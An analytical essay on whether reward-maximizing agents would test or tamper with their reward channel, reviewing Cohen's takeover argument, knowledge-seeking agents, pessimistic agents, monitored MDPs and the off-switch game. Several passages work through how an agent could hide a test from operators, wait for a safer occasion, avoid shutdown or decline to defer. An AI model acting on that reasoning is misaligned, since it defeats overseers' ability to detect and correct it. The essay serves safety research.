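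In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compare a reward-seeking agent with a knowledge-seeking one, both of which have access to a "delusion box" that lets them alter what they observe. They show that the reward-seeking agent will use the box once the probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner, where *r* is the average reward the agent would get without using it. If *r* is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83, slightly above the 0.8 at which Cohen's agent would tamper without a test in the example above. The threshold is higher because Ring and Orseau assume that an agent that leaves the box alone gets the maximum reward if the box does not exist.

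The knowledge-seeking agent's goal does not include reward. The agent starts with a prior probability for every possible environment and tries to rule out as much of that probability as it can by some future step. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will not use the delusion box consistently. Observations that it writes for itself are compatible with every environment that contains a delusion box, so it has to let the real observations through to learn which of those environments it is in. They argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

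In the magic box example, a knowledge-seeking agent would probably put up the card too, but only for what it could learn. It would have no reason to leave the card there, since the card would hide the box and teach the agent nothing more. It might also interfere with the wire and the memory cell to see what happened. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploring against exploiting what they already know, so the reward lost during a test would not deter them.

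The two agents would also value the card test most at different values of *p*. One kind of knowledge-seeking agent maximizes information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty as measured by entropy. A perfect test is worth the most to this agent at *p* = 0.5, where it provides one bit of information. The reward maximizer in the example values the test most at *p* = 0.8, where it provides only about 0.72 bits.

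In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) refine the earlier definition of a knowledge-seeking agent. Their agent does not treat random noise as information, and it avoids actions that would trap it permanently. They show that it even learns to predict the consequences of actions it never takes. A reward maximizer would give up reward to gain that kind of knowledge only if the knowledge might change what it does.

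## Whether the test is cheap

Cohen's argument requires only one test that gives up less reward than the answer is worth, and he thinks a brilliant agent will very likely find one. An interviewer on Hear This Idea added, and Cohen agreed, that an agent doing useful work in the real world has a huge number of possible actions, some of which will be experiments. For example, the agent could hold up a card, shine a lamp that makes the software misread a digit, or ask a visitor to stand in front of the camera with a sign.

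When the agent has a long future, the reward lost to the test also looks small compared with the value of the answer. An agent that would have earned 0.8 per step loses at most 4 units of reward by spending five steps on a card. In the earlier example, the answer was worth 100,000 units to an agent with even odds and a million steps left.

A chess program has far fewer options, perhaps twenty moves at a time, and none of them gives it access to the equipment that reports who won. Cohen said it would be tricky for a program to choose pawn moves that send a message to the people watching. Each odd move would also make the program more likely to lose.

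In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter set the condition that testing must not risk much reward. This includes reward the agent might lose as well as reward it is sure to give up. Holding up a card for one step takes almost no time, but if there is a one-in-ten chance that someone will switch the agent off for it, the agent's expected loss is a tenth of all the reward it could still get.

### Short horizons

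Cohen exempts the most myopic agents because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time they care about. He finds it hard to imagine that an agent would take over the world if it cared only about the next hour. He adds that designers should ask how long the agent would need to break the clock that ends the hour.

An agent's horizon could be too short for a takeover but long enough to make the card test well worth running. For example, an agent with a one-hour horizon that receives a reward every second has 3,600 steps. If the odds are even and its ordinary policy earns 0.8 per step, learning the test's result would raise its expected reward by 360 units.

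Cohen has also proposed combining a short horizon with physical isolation. A human operator sits in a sealed room with the agent, which can act only by displaying text and maximizes only the rewards it gets before the operator leaves. This agent could still test its reward channel by persuading the operator to enter a reward it had not earned. Cohen accepts that it might manipulate the operator into rewarding false statements, which he calls bad but not a disaster.

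The agent in the sealed room can learn from all its earlier sessions, but it cares only about the current one. If it ran a test in one session, it would start every later session knowing the result. It would not count the benefit to later sessions when deciding whether to test, which helps the designers. But they would need the test to be unattractive in every session.

### What the agent gives up

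The reward lost during a test can be tiny. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the card shows 0.9. If the proximal model is true, the agent receives 0.9 instead of 0.6 while the card is up. If the distal model is true, the agent still receives whatever the box shows, which falls only if the world gets worse while the agent is busy with the card.

Effort matters even less, because it affects the agent's choice only if it takes time away from rewarded work or lowers the number on the box. Cohen points out that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how anyone would build this into an agent that simply picks actions to maximize reward. One of the interviewers suggested that designers could make a test more laborious with tamper-proof wires or a metal cage around the equipment. Cohen replied that lasting control of the channel was already very hard in his model, since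 the agent would have to take over the world. Such barriers might be more effective against a brief test, because an agent unscrewing a sealed case is easier to notice than one holding up a card.

The agent could lose far more reward from the operators' response. Cohen says that if the agent did something less than taking over the world to raise the number its camera records, people would make a fuss and turn it off. He says the same of an agent that does "anything that looks bad." He argues from this that tampering would not benefit the agent unless it also made sure that nobody could stop it. The risk of being turned off also counts against testing, since the agent has to run the test before it can prevent people from stopping it.

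Cohen was talking about attempts to collect reward, and operators might be more forgiving of a card that was up for one second. But they would have trouble telling a brief test from tampering, because the test looks just like the first second of tampering. So the assumption that a test has little downside for the agent depends on whether the agent can keep operators from noticing the test, or at least from understanding it.

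### Would anyone notice?

If the operators record only the agent's rewards, a single 0.9 will probably not stand out. If they also record the number on the box, they can see that the two numbers differed on that step, which is the same evidence the agent has.

The agent could make the difference smaller by writing 0.61 on the card when the box shows 0.60. If every reading is exact, this separates the two models just as well as writing 0.9. If the readings are noisy, the number the agent needs grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a difference of 0.01 takes about 900 times as many readings as a difference of 0.3. Operators who keep both records would collect the same readings, so a test long enough to convince the agent could in principle convince them too. The agent still has an advantage because it knows which steps to look at, while the operators would have to search the whole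 record, where some odd readings will occur by chance.

Operators who found a mismatch would still have to work out what caused it. A mismatch that lasts one step looks like a minor fault, since lenses get dirty and cleaners walk past cameras. Repeated mismatches would look less like a minor fault, and an agent with imperfect equipment might need several tests. If each of two tests has a 5% chance of exposing the agent, the chance that at least one exposes it is almost 10%.

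Maintenance would give the agent a better excuse to run the card test, since a technician checking a device that reads digits might well do the same thing and hold up a card with a known number on it. An agent whose duties included maintaining its own camera could run the test with permission, unless the designers disconnected the reward during maintenance. This supports Cohen's view that a clever agent with many options will find a test that sacrifices little, at least where designers give the agent broad responsibilities and have not considered what it might learn from them.

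### How much risk is worth taking

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how small the chance of shutdown would have to be for the test to be worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that the operators notice the test and shut the agent down for good, after which it earns nothing. As before, *p* is the probability the agent assigns to the proximal model, the ordinary policy earns *h* per step, and tampering earns 1 per step if the proximal model is true. The calculation assumes that the test always gives the right answer and has no other downside, and that the agent would follow the ordinary policy if it couldn't test.

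An agent that tests and gets away with it expects to earn *p* + (1 − *p*)*h* per step, and it gets away with it with probability 1 − *q*. The test is worth running if

(1 − *q*)·[*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*] > *h*

The two sides are equal when

*q* = *p*(1 − *h*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.8, the highest chance of shutdown that the agent should accept is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If the ordinary policy earns 0.99 per step, this limit drops to about 0.5%. The table gives the limit for several cases.

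| Probability of the proximal model | Ordinary policy earns 0.5 | Ordinary policy earns 0.8 | Ordinary policy earns 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 0.5% |

An agent that is already doing well should tolerate very little risk, because it can gain only a little more reward and could lose almost all of what it has.

The horizon does not appear in the formula. A long horizon makes the loss of a few steps negligible, but shutdown takes away all future reward, so the possible loss grows with the horizon as fast as the possible gain. An agent with a million steps left should therefore accept no higher chance of shutdown than an agent with a thousand. This seems to be the main weakness in the argument that the agent gives up little by testing, since that argument relies on a long horizon.

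A gentler response from the operators would change the result. If they only took the card down and let the agent go back to work, the agent would still earn *h* per step. Getting caught would then leave it no worse off than if it had never tested, so it could accept any value of *q*.

The formula also assumes that the agent can tamper freely once it knows that tampering works. If Cohen is right about how people would react, many agents could not. Suppose tampering itself carries a 10% chance of immediate shutdown. With *p* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.8, the highest acceptable risk for the test falls from 11% to about 6%. If the chance of shutdown from tampering is above 20%, even an agent sure of the proximal model would do better with the ordinary policy. An agent facing that risk would have no immediate use for the test result, although it might want it for later, when the agent was harder to stop.

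### Waiting for a safer occasion

A defender of the argument can reply that the agent could wait to test until the operators are on holiday, trust it with maintenance, or can no longer switch it off. In the earlier example with even odds, each step of waiting gives up about 0.1 units of reward, a small loss compared with a shutdown.

Suppose that testing now carries a 5% chance of shutdown and that waiting would reduce it to 1%. An agent that tests now expects to earn 0.855 per step over its horizon. An agent that waits earns 0.8 per step until the safer occasion arrives and expects 0.891 per step after that. Waiting is better if the safer occasion arrives within about the first 40% of the agent's remaining horizon, which is 400 steps for an agent with 1,000 left and 400,000 for an agent with a million left. An agent that discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step should wait at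 most about 50 steps. So the far-sighted agents in Cohen's argument are also the ones that can wait longest for a safer occasion and still come out ahead.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason not to delay the test. It studies agents that can see a reward only by accepting a penalty, and argues that the best strategy is to look at the start and then stop for good. If an agent decides not to look on one step, it has the same information on the next step and less time to use it, so looking can only have become less valuable.

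This reasoning assumes that the agent would lose the same amount by testing at any time. Cohen's agent would wait because it expected the risk to fall, but it might be wrong. The designers could install a second camera or replace the agent with a newer one before a safer time came. While it waits, the agent follows the ordinary policy, so its operators see the same good behavior as from an agent convinced of the distal model. A long record of good behavior is therefore weak evidence that an agent would never run the test.

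### Agents that pay to see their reward

In the setting that Krueger and colleagues study, the agent chooses an action at every step and whether to see the resulting reward. Seeing a reward subtracts some amount from the agent's total, and rewards that it doesn't see still count toward that total. Their example is a clinical trial in which the reward is how well a patient does, and finding that out takes an expensive medical test.

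The fee makes learning much more costly in the worst case. For a gambler choosing among slot machines over *n* rounds, worst-case regret (the winnings lost by not knowing the best machine) grows in proportion to *n*^(1/2) if seeing the winnings is free, and *n*^(2/3) if there is a fee to see them. For a million rounds these come to 1,000 and 10,000, leaving aside constant factors. The difference comes from machines that are almost equally good. Without the fee, the gambler loses very little by playing the slightly worse machine while finding out which it is, but with the fee, the gambler loses the full amount of it on every look.

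Some common exploration strategies can't determine when an agent should give up reward for a reading. An optimistic agent chooses whatever might turn out best, and taking a reading is never best in itself, because the same action without one always earns more reward. An agent that considers only the value of the next reading usually stops too early, since one more reading rarely changes its decision. This happened in the earlier example, where the agent saw no value in one card test because it needed two to change its policy.

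Krueger and colleagues' rule for slot machines estimates how many looks it would take for the agent to favor a different machine. The agent looks if the total fee for those looks is small enough compared with what it expects to lose by settling on its current favorite. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with fees of 2 and 50, this rule came close to the best alternative but never beat it, though it handled changes in the fee better.

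They also ran agents for 4,096 episodes in small simulated worlds, where each look at a reward deducted either 1 or 10 from the agent's total. In one world, most of the states lay on every possible route. Agents that estimated the value of information did well there because they didn't use looks on rewards they would collect anyway. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the same agents earned more reward but looked so often that simpler methods did better after deductions. When the deduction was large, an agent that never looked did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agents started out optimistic.

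### Monitored decision processes

Since 2024, researchers at the University of Alberta have studied a more general version of the problem, in which the agent may have to do more than pay a fee to see its reward. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a monitor, a separate process that determines what the agent sees of its reward. The agent may have to press a button, carry a device or move to a room with sensors, and may still see nothing. The paper's example is a household robot that gets feedback only when its owner is home or a sensor is working.

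*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic agent never pushes the button. It assigns both coins the highest possible value, so it keeps collecting the nearer one, and nothing it observes corrects the mistake. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it at some point to discover this. The paper's solution is to send the agent regularly to whatever it has tried least, even if that looks like a bad choice.

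*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that outperformed this one in 43 of 48 test environments and matched it in the other five. In one task, reaching a treasure chest earned a reward of 1, touching a snake earned −10, and certain squares also gave −10, which the agent could never see. Turning on a monitor let the agent see its other rewards, either every time or only 5% of the time depending on the version, but subtracted 0.2 per step. In both versions the agent learned to reach the treasure, avoid the squares it could never check and leave the monitor off. It learned much more slowly when rewards were visible only 5% of the time, although knowing in advance how the monitor worked let it find the best policy in 30% fewer steps. The paper also gives a theoretical limit on how long the agent can keep doing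 badly. This limit is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so it becomes twenty times as large when that chance falls from 100% to 5%.

The newest results come from *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026), which uses neural networks so that an agent can guess rewards it hasn't seen. The agent waters plants on a ten-by-ten grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for each step on which it asks to see its reward. An agent that learned to predict its rewards soon stopped asking and did nearly as well as possible. Another agent never stopped asking, because it counted every unseen reward as zero. It valued watering a plant only when it saw the reward, much as an agent convinced of the proximal model would.

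In a second experiment, the agent could see its rewards only in the left half of the room, but it learned to water plants equally well in both halves. Its average squared error in predicting rewards was also almost the same in both, with a ratio of 1.004. The researchers then added cacti to the right half, where watering one reduced the agent's reward by 1. The agent watered them about as often as the plants, and the ratio of its errors rose to more than two billion. It had never seen a cactus where it could see its rewards, and no fee would have let it check. More cautious agents, which planned for the worst of several predictions, watered some unfamiliar plants about a fifth as often.

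### Looking at a reward and changing it

An agent that gives up reward to observe its reward differs from Cohen's agent in what it can gain. In the Alberta framework, the monitor affects what the agent sees but not how well it has done. If the household robot spills water while its owner is out, it loses reward whether or not anyone finds the puddle. Parisi and colleagues want the robot to understand that damaging a sensor doesn't avoid the penalty. This matches the distal model, whereas under the proximal model the agent gains by changing the number in the channel.

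The framework's guarantees also assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. Kazemipour and colleagues adopt this assumption to rule out cases such as a monitor that always shows zero. A card with a false number would violate the assumption, so their results don't cover the situation that Cohen's agent would try to create. The assumption also wouldn't protect designers who used these algorithms with a real camera, because the program would record 0.9 as the true reward for having a card in front of the camera, and the agent could learn to keep one there. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave untruthful rewards to future work.

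Krueger and colleagues' agent knows the penalty for looking at its reward before it looks, and its designers want it to look when that would help. An agent that interferes with its reward may not learn the penalty until its operators react. The watering agent stopped asking once it could predict its rewards and then did its job, whereas an agent that receives the number on the card has a reason to interfere again, for longer.

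*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a forum post that generalizes Krueger and colleagues' setting, describes a case in between. An agent that wants paperclips uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see what it has made, but this sends the machinery out of control and ruins the metal. The agent has to look occasionally to learn what the levers do, then keep the shutter closed to have any paperclips. Looking changes what the agent cares about, as a card might, but the agent can always start again with the levers. The post proves a limit on how much such an agent loses while learning, assuming that no mistake is permanent. It notes that the agent's death usually is permanent, and so is the kind of shutdown in the calculation above.

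## Whether a cautious agent would take the risk

A cautious agent might leave the card alone for either of two reasons. It might maximize expected reward but believe the test could end in disaster. Or it might follow a decision rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and so turn down a test that an expected-reward maximizer with the same beliefs would run. Experience might teach an agent to expect disaster, but designers would have to choose or train the decision rule.

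### Traps

A trap is a situation that an agent cannot leave and that lowers the reward it can get, such as being switched off for good. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning excludes traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can always get from any state to any other. In such an environment the agent can recover from every mistake, so it can safely try anything.

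Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study agents with a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In its strong form, the agent's expected future reward must eventually approach the best it could get from its current position, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Even an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, because no policy would do better from there.

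Even so, an agent with this guarantee has to try everything. Suppose it has many chances to hold up a card for five steps, and it gives up after twenty tries. Its experience is consistent with an environment in which the twenty-first try brings the maximum reward forever. The guarantee also covers that environment, where the agent would permanently fall short by never trying again. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries, so the agent must carry out every such plan infinitely often. If one of these plans has some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, it will eventually destroy the agent with probability 1.

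An asymptotically optimal agent can avoid destroying itself only by losing its opportunities to do so. "Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" calls this incapacitation, because a real-world agent that cannot reach any dangerous situation has lost much of its ability to act. The paper's proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, but the paper notes that the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far end up destroyed or incapacitated even without that assumption.

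An agent that tries everything would, for that reason alone, certainly test its reward channel if it kept getting the chance. Cohen's 2022 argument instead concerns an agent that weighs what it might gain from a test against what it might lose. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, works this way. It is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward and a 25% chance that it does so from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the action will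 never give a reward rises to 102 in 103, and another try would lower its expected average reward to less than 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying, even though the action might still give a reward later. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, and being bothered by never being able to find out.

An expected-reward maximizer could decline the card test for the same reason. For an agent with even odds and an ordinary policy that earns 0.8 per step, the earlier limit of about 11% on the chance of permanent shutdown applies to any trap that yields no reward. The limit is on the probability the agent assigns to the trap, even if the trap is imaginary.

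The paper's own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor such as a human expert. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to ask the mentor to take over. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. But this probably wouldn't keep it away from the card. When Mentee acts for itself, it follows a plan that maximizes expected reward over all its models of the world, and such a plan can include steps taken to learn something.

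### A belief that prevents its own correction

An agent that wrongly believes in a trap may never discover its mistake. Leike and Hutter prove an extreme version of this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). For any computable policy, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that assigns most of its probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The rest of the probability goes to an ordinary mixture of all the environments AIXI considers.

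The two parts have probabilities in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. This ratio doesn't change while the agent follows the policy, because both parts predict the same observations and rewards. If the agent deviates, it expects no reward under the first part and at most 1 per step under the second, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) per step. The agent therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε per step. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that deviating leads to hell, so it would not deviate from a policy that it expects to earn 0.8 per step.

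This agent gives some probability to every environment it could be in, including those where the card is harmless, but it never collects the evidence that it is in one of them. A later version of the proof, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, pairs each environment with an otherwise identical but much more probable one that sends the agent to hell if it deviates.

A much weaker belief would be enough to deter the agent. In the running example, even an agent that was sure of the proximal model would avoid the card if it thought the chance of a trap was above 20%.

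Dogmatic priors conflict with the assumption that an agent would lose little by running the test. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen words this assumption so that it must hold under both the distal and the proximal model. A dogmatic agent could find the two models equally likely and still expect the test to ruin it under either one. Leike and Hutter also show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some prior. An agent that plans rationally therefore won't necessarily run the test. Its prior also has to give the test a reasonable chance of being harmless.

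Leike and Hutter describe their priors as unlucky or adversarial choices, and an agent is unlikely to start with one by accident. Cohen argues in the essay that an agent is dogmatic if it dismisses hypotheses a person would find reasonable, and that dogmatism tends to damage general competence. He uses this argument to defend a different assumption, that the agent takes the proximal model seriously, but it seems to apply here too, because an agent that expected hell after every deviation could not learn a new job.

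A narrower belief, that operators shut down any agent that touches its reward equipment, would do less harm because it would hardly affect the agent's ordinary work. Designers might teach the agent this belief by letting it see what happened to other agents. But an agent that learned the belief from evidence could also lose it through evidence, for instance by seeing another agent tamper without being shut down. The dogmatic prior in the theorem is so stable because nothing the agent sees while following the policy is evidence for or against it.

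### An agent that plans for the worst

In the essay, Cohen gives the pessimistic agent from his work with Hutter as his counterexample to the assumption of rational planning. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines the agent mathematically but offers no practical way to build a powerful one. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), presents the agent as showing that designers can avoid the assumptions behind the 2022 argument.

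The agent updates the probabilities of its world models by Bayes' rule. It then keeps models in order from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, and β is 0.95, it keeps the first four. It scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that policy has under any of the kept models, and follows the policy with the highest score. The designers can make the agent more pessimistic by raising β, which makes it keep more models.

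An agent like this has little reason to try anything new, so it also has a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the agent's best score by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever all the agent's plans score 0. For example, if the agent's best plan scores 0.3, the mentor's calculated score is 0.8, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the mentor has a 25% chance of choosing the next action.

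Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that its chance of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes. The agent does better than its mentor in one simple case, where the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

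Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, they consider a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can favor the true model over its twin. If the agent keeps the twin, every plan that would immediately cause the event scores 0, so the agent chooses another plan or hands control to the mentor.

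The chance that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor has is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior probability. If that prior is 0.001, β has to be at least 0.99999 to guarantee that the chance is at most 1%. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, as long as the agent's models are complex enough to recognize it. But they would have trouble choosing β, because they can't know the prior probability of a twin they haven't thought of.

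### Scoring the card test

In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter apply the design to a choice much like the one in Cohen's later magic box example. An operator in Oxford types in rewards, and the agent is unsure whether its reward depends on the operator's satisfaction or on what someone enters at the keyboard. They write that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from experimenting to find out. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would value wireheading no more highly than the satisfaction model predicts, and that value would presumably be low. They call this argument informal and do not claim to have settled the matter.

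The argument works well for lasting tampering but less well for a brief test. To see why, suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and the test uses up one unit of reward. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the distal model, 0.49 to the proximal model, and 0.01 to a trap model in which putting anything in front of the camera leads to zero reward forever. The table shows the average reward per step.

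| Plan | Distal | Proximal | Trap | Worst of distal and proximal | Worst of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tampering | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then choose | 0.799 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 |

An expected-reward maximizer would run the test, which it values at about 0.89. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps only the distal and proximal models and declines the test by just 0.001. The margin is small because the agent can still return to the ordinary policy if the distal model turns out to be true, so at worst it wastes one unit of reward. If testing lost no reward, the agent would be indifferent. With β = 0.995, it also keeps the trap model, and the test scores 0. The agent's firm refusal therefore depends on keeping a model in which the test is a disaster.

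The less pessimistic agent would accept the test if the test yielded slightly more reward than the ordinary policy under both models, which could happen if the operators rewarded the agent for checking its own camera. It might also tamper without testing first. If it gave the proximal model a probability of 0.96 and β were 0.95, it would keep only that model, and tampering would score 1. Ordinary readings can't make the agent that confident, but it might start out that confident.

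The mentor could also undo the protection. Suppose the mentor holds a card in front of the camera to check that it works, and the agent receives the number on the card as its reward. The agent then drops both the trap model, which predicted zero reward, and the distal model, which predicted the number on the box. It has learned the result of the experiment without having to run it. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers only events that have never happened, so designers who rely on it would need a mentor who never tests the camera this way.

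Raising β strengthens the protection but makes the agent less useful. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting for itself and would be less likely to surpass human performance. He says it isn't clear how useful the agent would be.

The paper's view is more hopeful. It suggests judging a 99% pessimistic agent by how often people fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and its tentative answer is "very often". This seems right, but an agent that generalizes well enough to outperform people might also become 99% sure that a card in front of a camera is harmless. At β = 0.99, it could then drop the trap model before ever touching a card.

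### When free evidence is unwelcome

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points to two alternatives to maximizing expected utility under which an agent may refuse free information.

In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent starts from the value of a plan's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A risk-averse agent might use the square of the chance as the weight, so an even chance of 0 or 1 would be worth 0.25 instead of 0.5. Neth explains that agents like this avoid some evidence because they give special weight to the risk that it will mislead them.

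The card test can show how this happens. Suppose the two models are equally likely, the ordinary policy earns 0.8, and tampering earns 1 under the proximal model and 0 under the distal model. The agent can run a free test that is right 90% of the time. If the result favors the proximal model, tampering is worth 0.9² = 0.81, which is slightly more than 0.8, so the agent would tamper. But before the test, it sees a 5% chance of tampering by mistake and getting 0, a 50% chance of 0.8 and a 45% chance of 1. This is worth

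0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.45² ≈ 0.76

The cautious agent would rather keep the ordinary policy and not learn what the test would show. An expected-reward maximizer would value the plan to test at 0.85 and carry it out.

The agent would drop this refusal if the test were right 95% of the time, which would make the plan worth 0.806. It would also accept the weaker test if it could repeat it without penalty and tamper only after two results in favor of the proximal model, which would make the plan worth about 0.82. The card test is usually reliable and easy to repeat, so risk-weighting of this strength would rarely stop the agent from running it unless each repetition carried some danger.

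An agent may also refuse if it uses imprecise probabilities, which are ranges used where the evidence doesn't support a single number. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, among other philosophers, have found that such an agent can prefer not to receive free evidence. Suppose the agent ranks options by their lowest expected reward across the range. It thinks the distal and proximal models are equally likely, and this time the ordinary policy earns only 0.4. As far as the agent knows, the chance that its test gives a correct result could be anything from 10% to 90%.

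Before the test, tampering is worth 0.5 and the ordinary policy is worth 0.4. After the test, whatever the result, the probability of the proximal model could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Philosophers call this widening of the range dilation. Tampering would then be worth only 0.1 at worst, so the agent would choose the ordinary policy. The agent can foresee this, so it refuses the test and tampers straight away.

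Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends a milder kind of caution: training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, so that they would take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. Such a system still maximizes expected utility, so it would never refuse free information, but it would take fewer risks to get it. If an agent's utility were the square root of its reward, the highest chance of shutdown it should accept in the running example would fall from 11% to about 5.6%.

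### The off-switch game

Neth mainly argues against an argument that relies on machines valuing information. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the off-switch game, in which a robot wants to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person rejects the proposal, the robot does nothing, which amounts to being switched off.

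Neth takes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse for the robot if the person decides rationally, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

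Neth gives two reasons why a robot might not value learning, and so might not defer. It might follow one of the decision rules above, or it might not be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. The calculations that correct updating requires quickly become unmanageable as problems grow, and even approximating them is hard. Any machine can also malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced agent would know this about itself. Neth argues that if an agent thinks there is any chance it will update wrongly, there is some situation in which maximizing expected utility requires it to refuse free information.

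The other reason is that Alice's answer may be misleading. Suppose the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure she would like it. On average, booking without asking is worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is accurate. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer doesn't match her real preference, because of a poor connection or because she is deceiving herself, Rob does better by booking without asking. Rob would still be willing to hear her answer if it could book even after she said no, but deferring to her takes away that option.

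Valuing information makes a robot in the off-switch game defer to its designers, as they would want, but in Cohen's argument it leads an agent to interfere with its reward. If Neth is right, machines may be less obedient than the off-switch game suggests, but also less inclined to test their reward channels.

An agent that might misread a test's result has less reason to run the test, but how much less depends on the numbers. Neth needs only one situation in which the agent refuses information, because a single failure to defer would break a guarantee. The card test may not be one. With even odds and an ordinary policy that earns 0.8 per step, an agent that is sure to read a perfect test correctly can expect 0.9 per step from running it. Each percentage point of chance that it reads the result backwards lowers that by 0.005, so the agent would refuse a free test only if it put the chance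 above 20%. Doubts about its own reasoning would matter more to an agent with little to gain, such as one whose ordinary policy already earned 0.99.

### Whether ordinary progress leads to testing

Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce agents that plan rationally about information, unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it. He argues in the essay that an agent can hardly be extremely competent in the world if it chooses badly what to learn about.

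This argument is convincing where developers keep the versions of an agent that ask good questions. But developers can also build cautious agents without worrying about safety. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen praises RAMBO, a method by Marc Rigter and colleagues for learning from a fixed set of past data. It trains one neural network to find a policy that earns high reward, and another to find the least favorable model that still fits the data. Rigter's team reached this idea independently of Cohen, in a field where pessimism improves performance because the agent can't test its guesses by acting on them.

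Many developers also keep a system close to human behavior while training it for reward. Cohen says in the essay that this could lead some advanced agents to avoid the assumption by accident. He compares it to quantilization, in which an agent imitates a person's better behavior, for instance by choosing from the top tenth of what they might do. Such an agent would put up a card only if a person might do so.

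Even this has a weakness, which Cohen explained on the podcast. An imitator can't predict with certainty what a person would do, so it might give card tricks a one-in-a-million chance. If the designers let the agent choose from the top trillionth of behavior, that chance is easily high enough for the agent to pick a card trick. Cohen expects that staying close to human behavior will become much less useful as agents surpass people.

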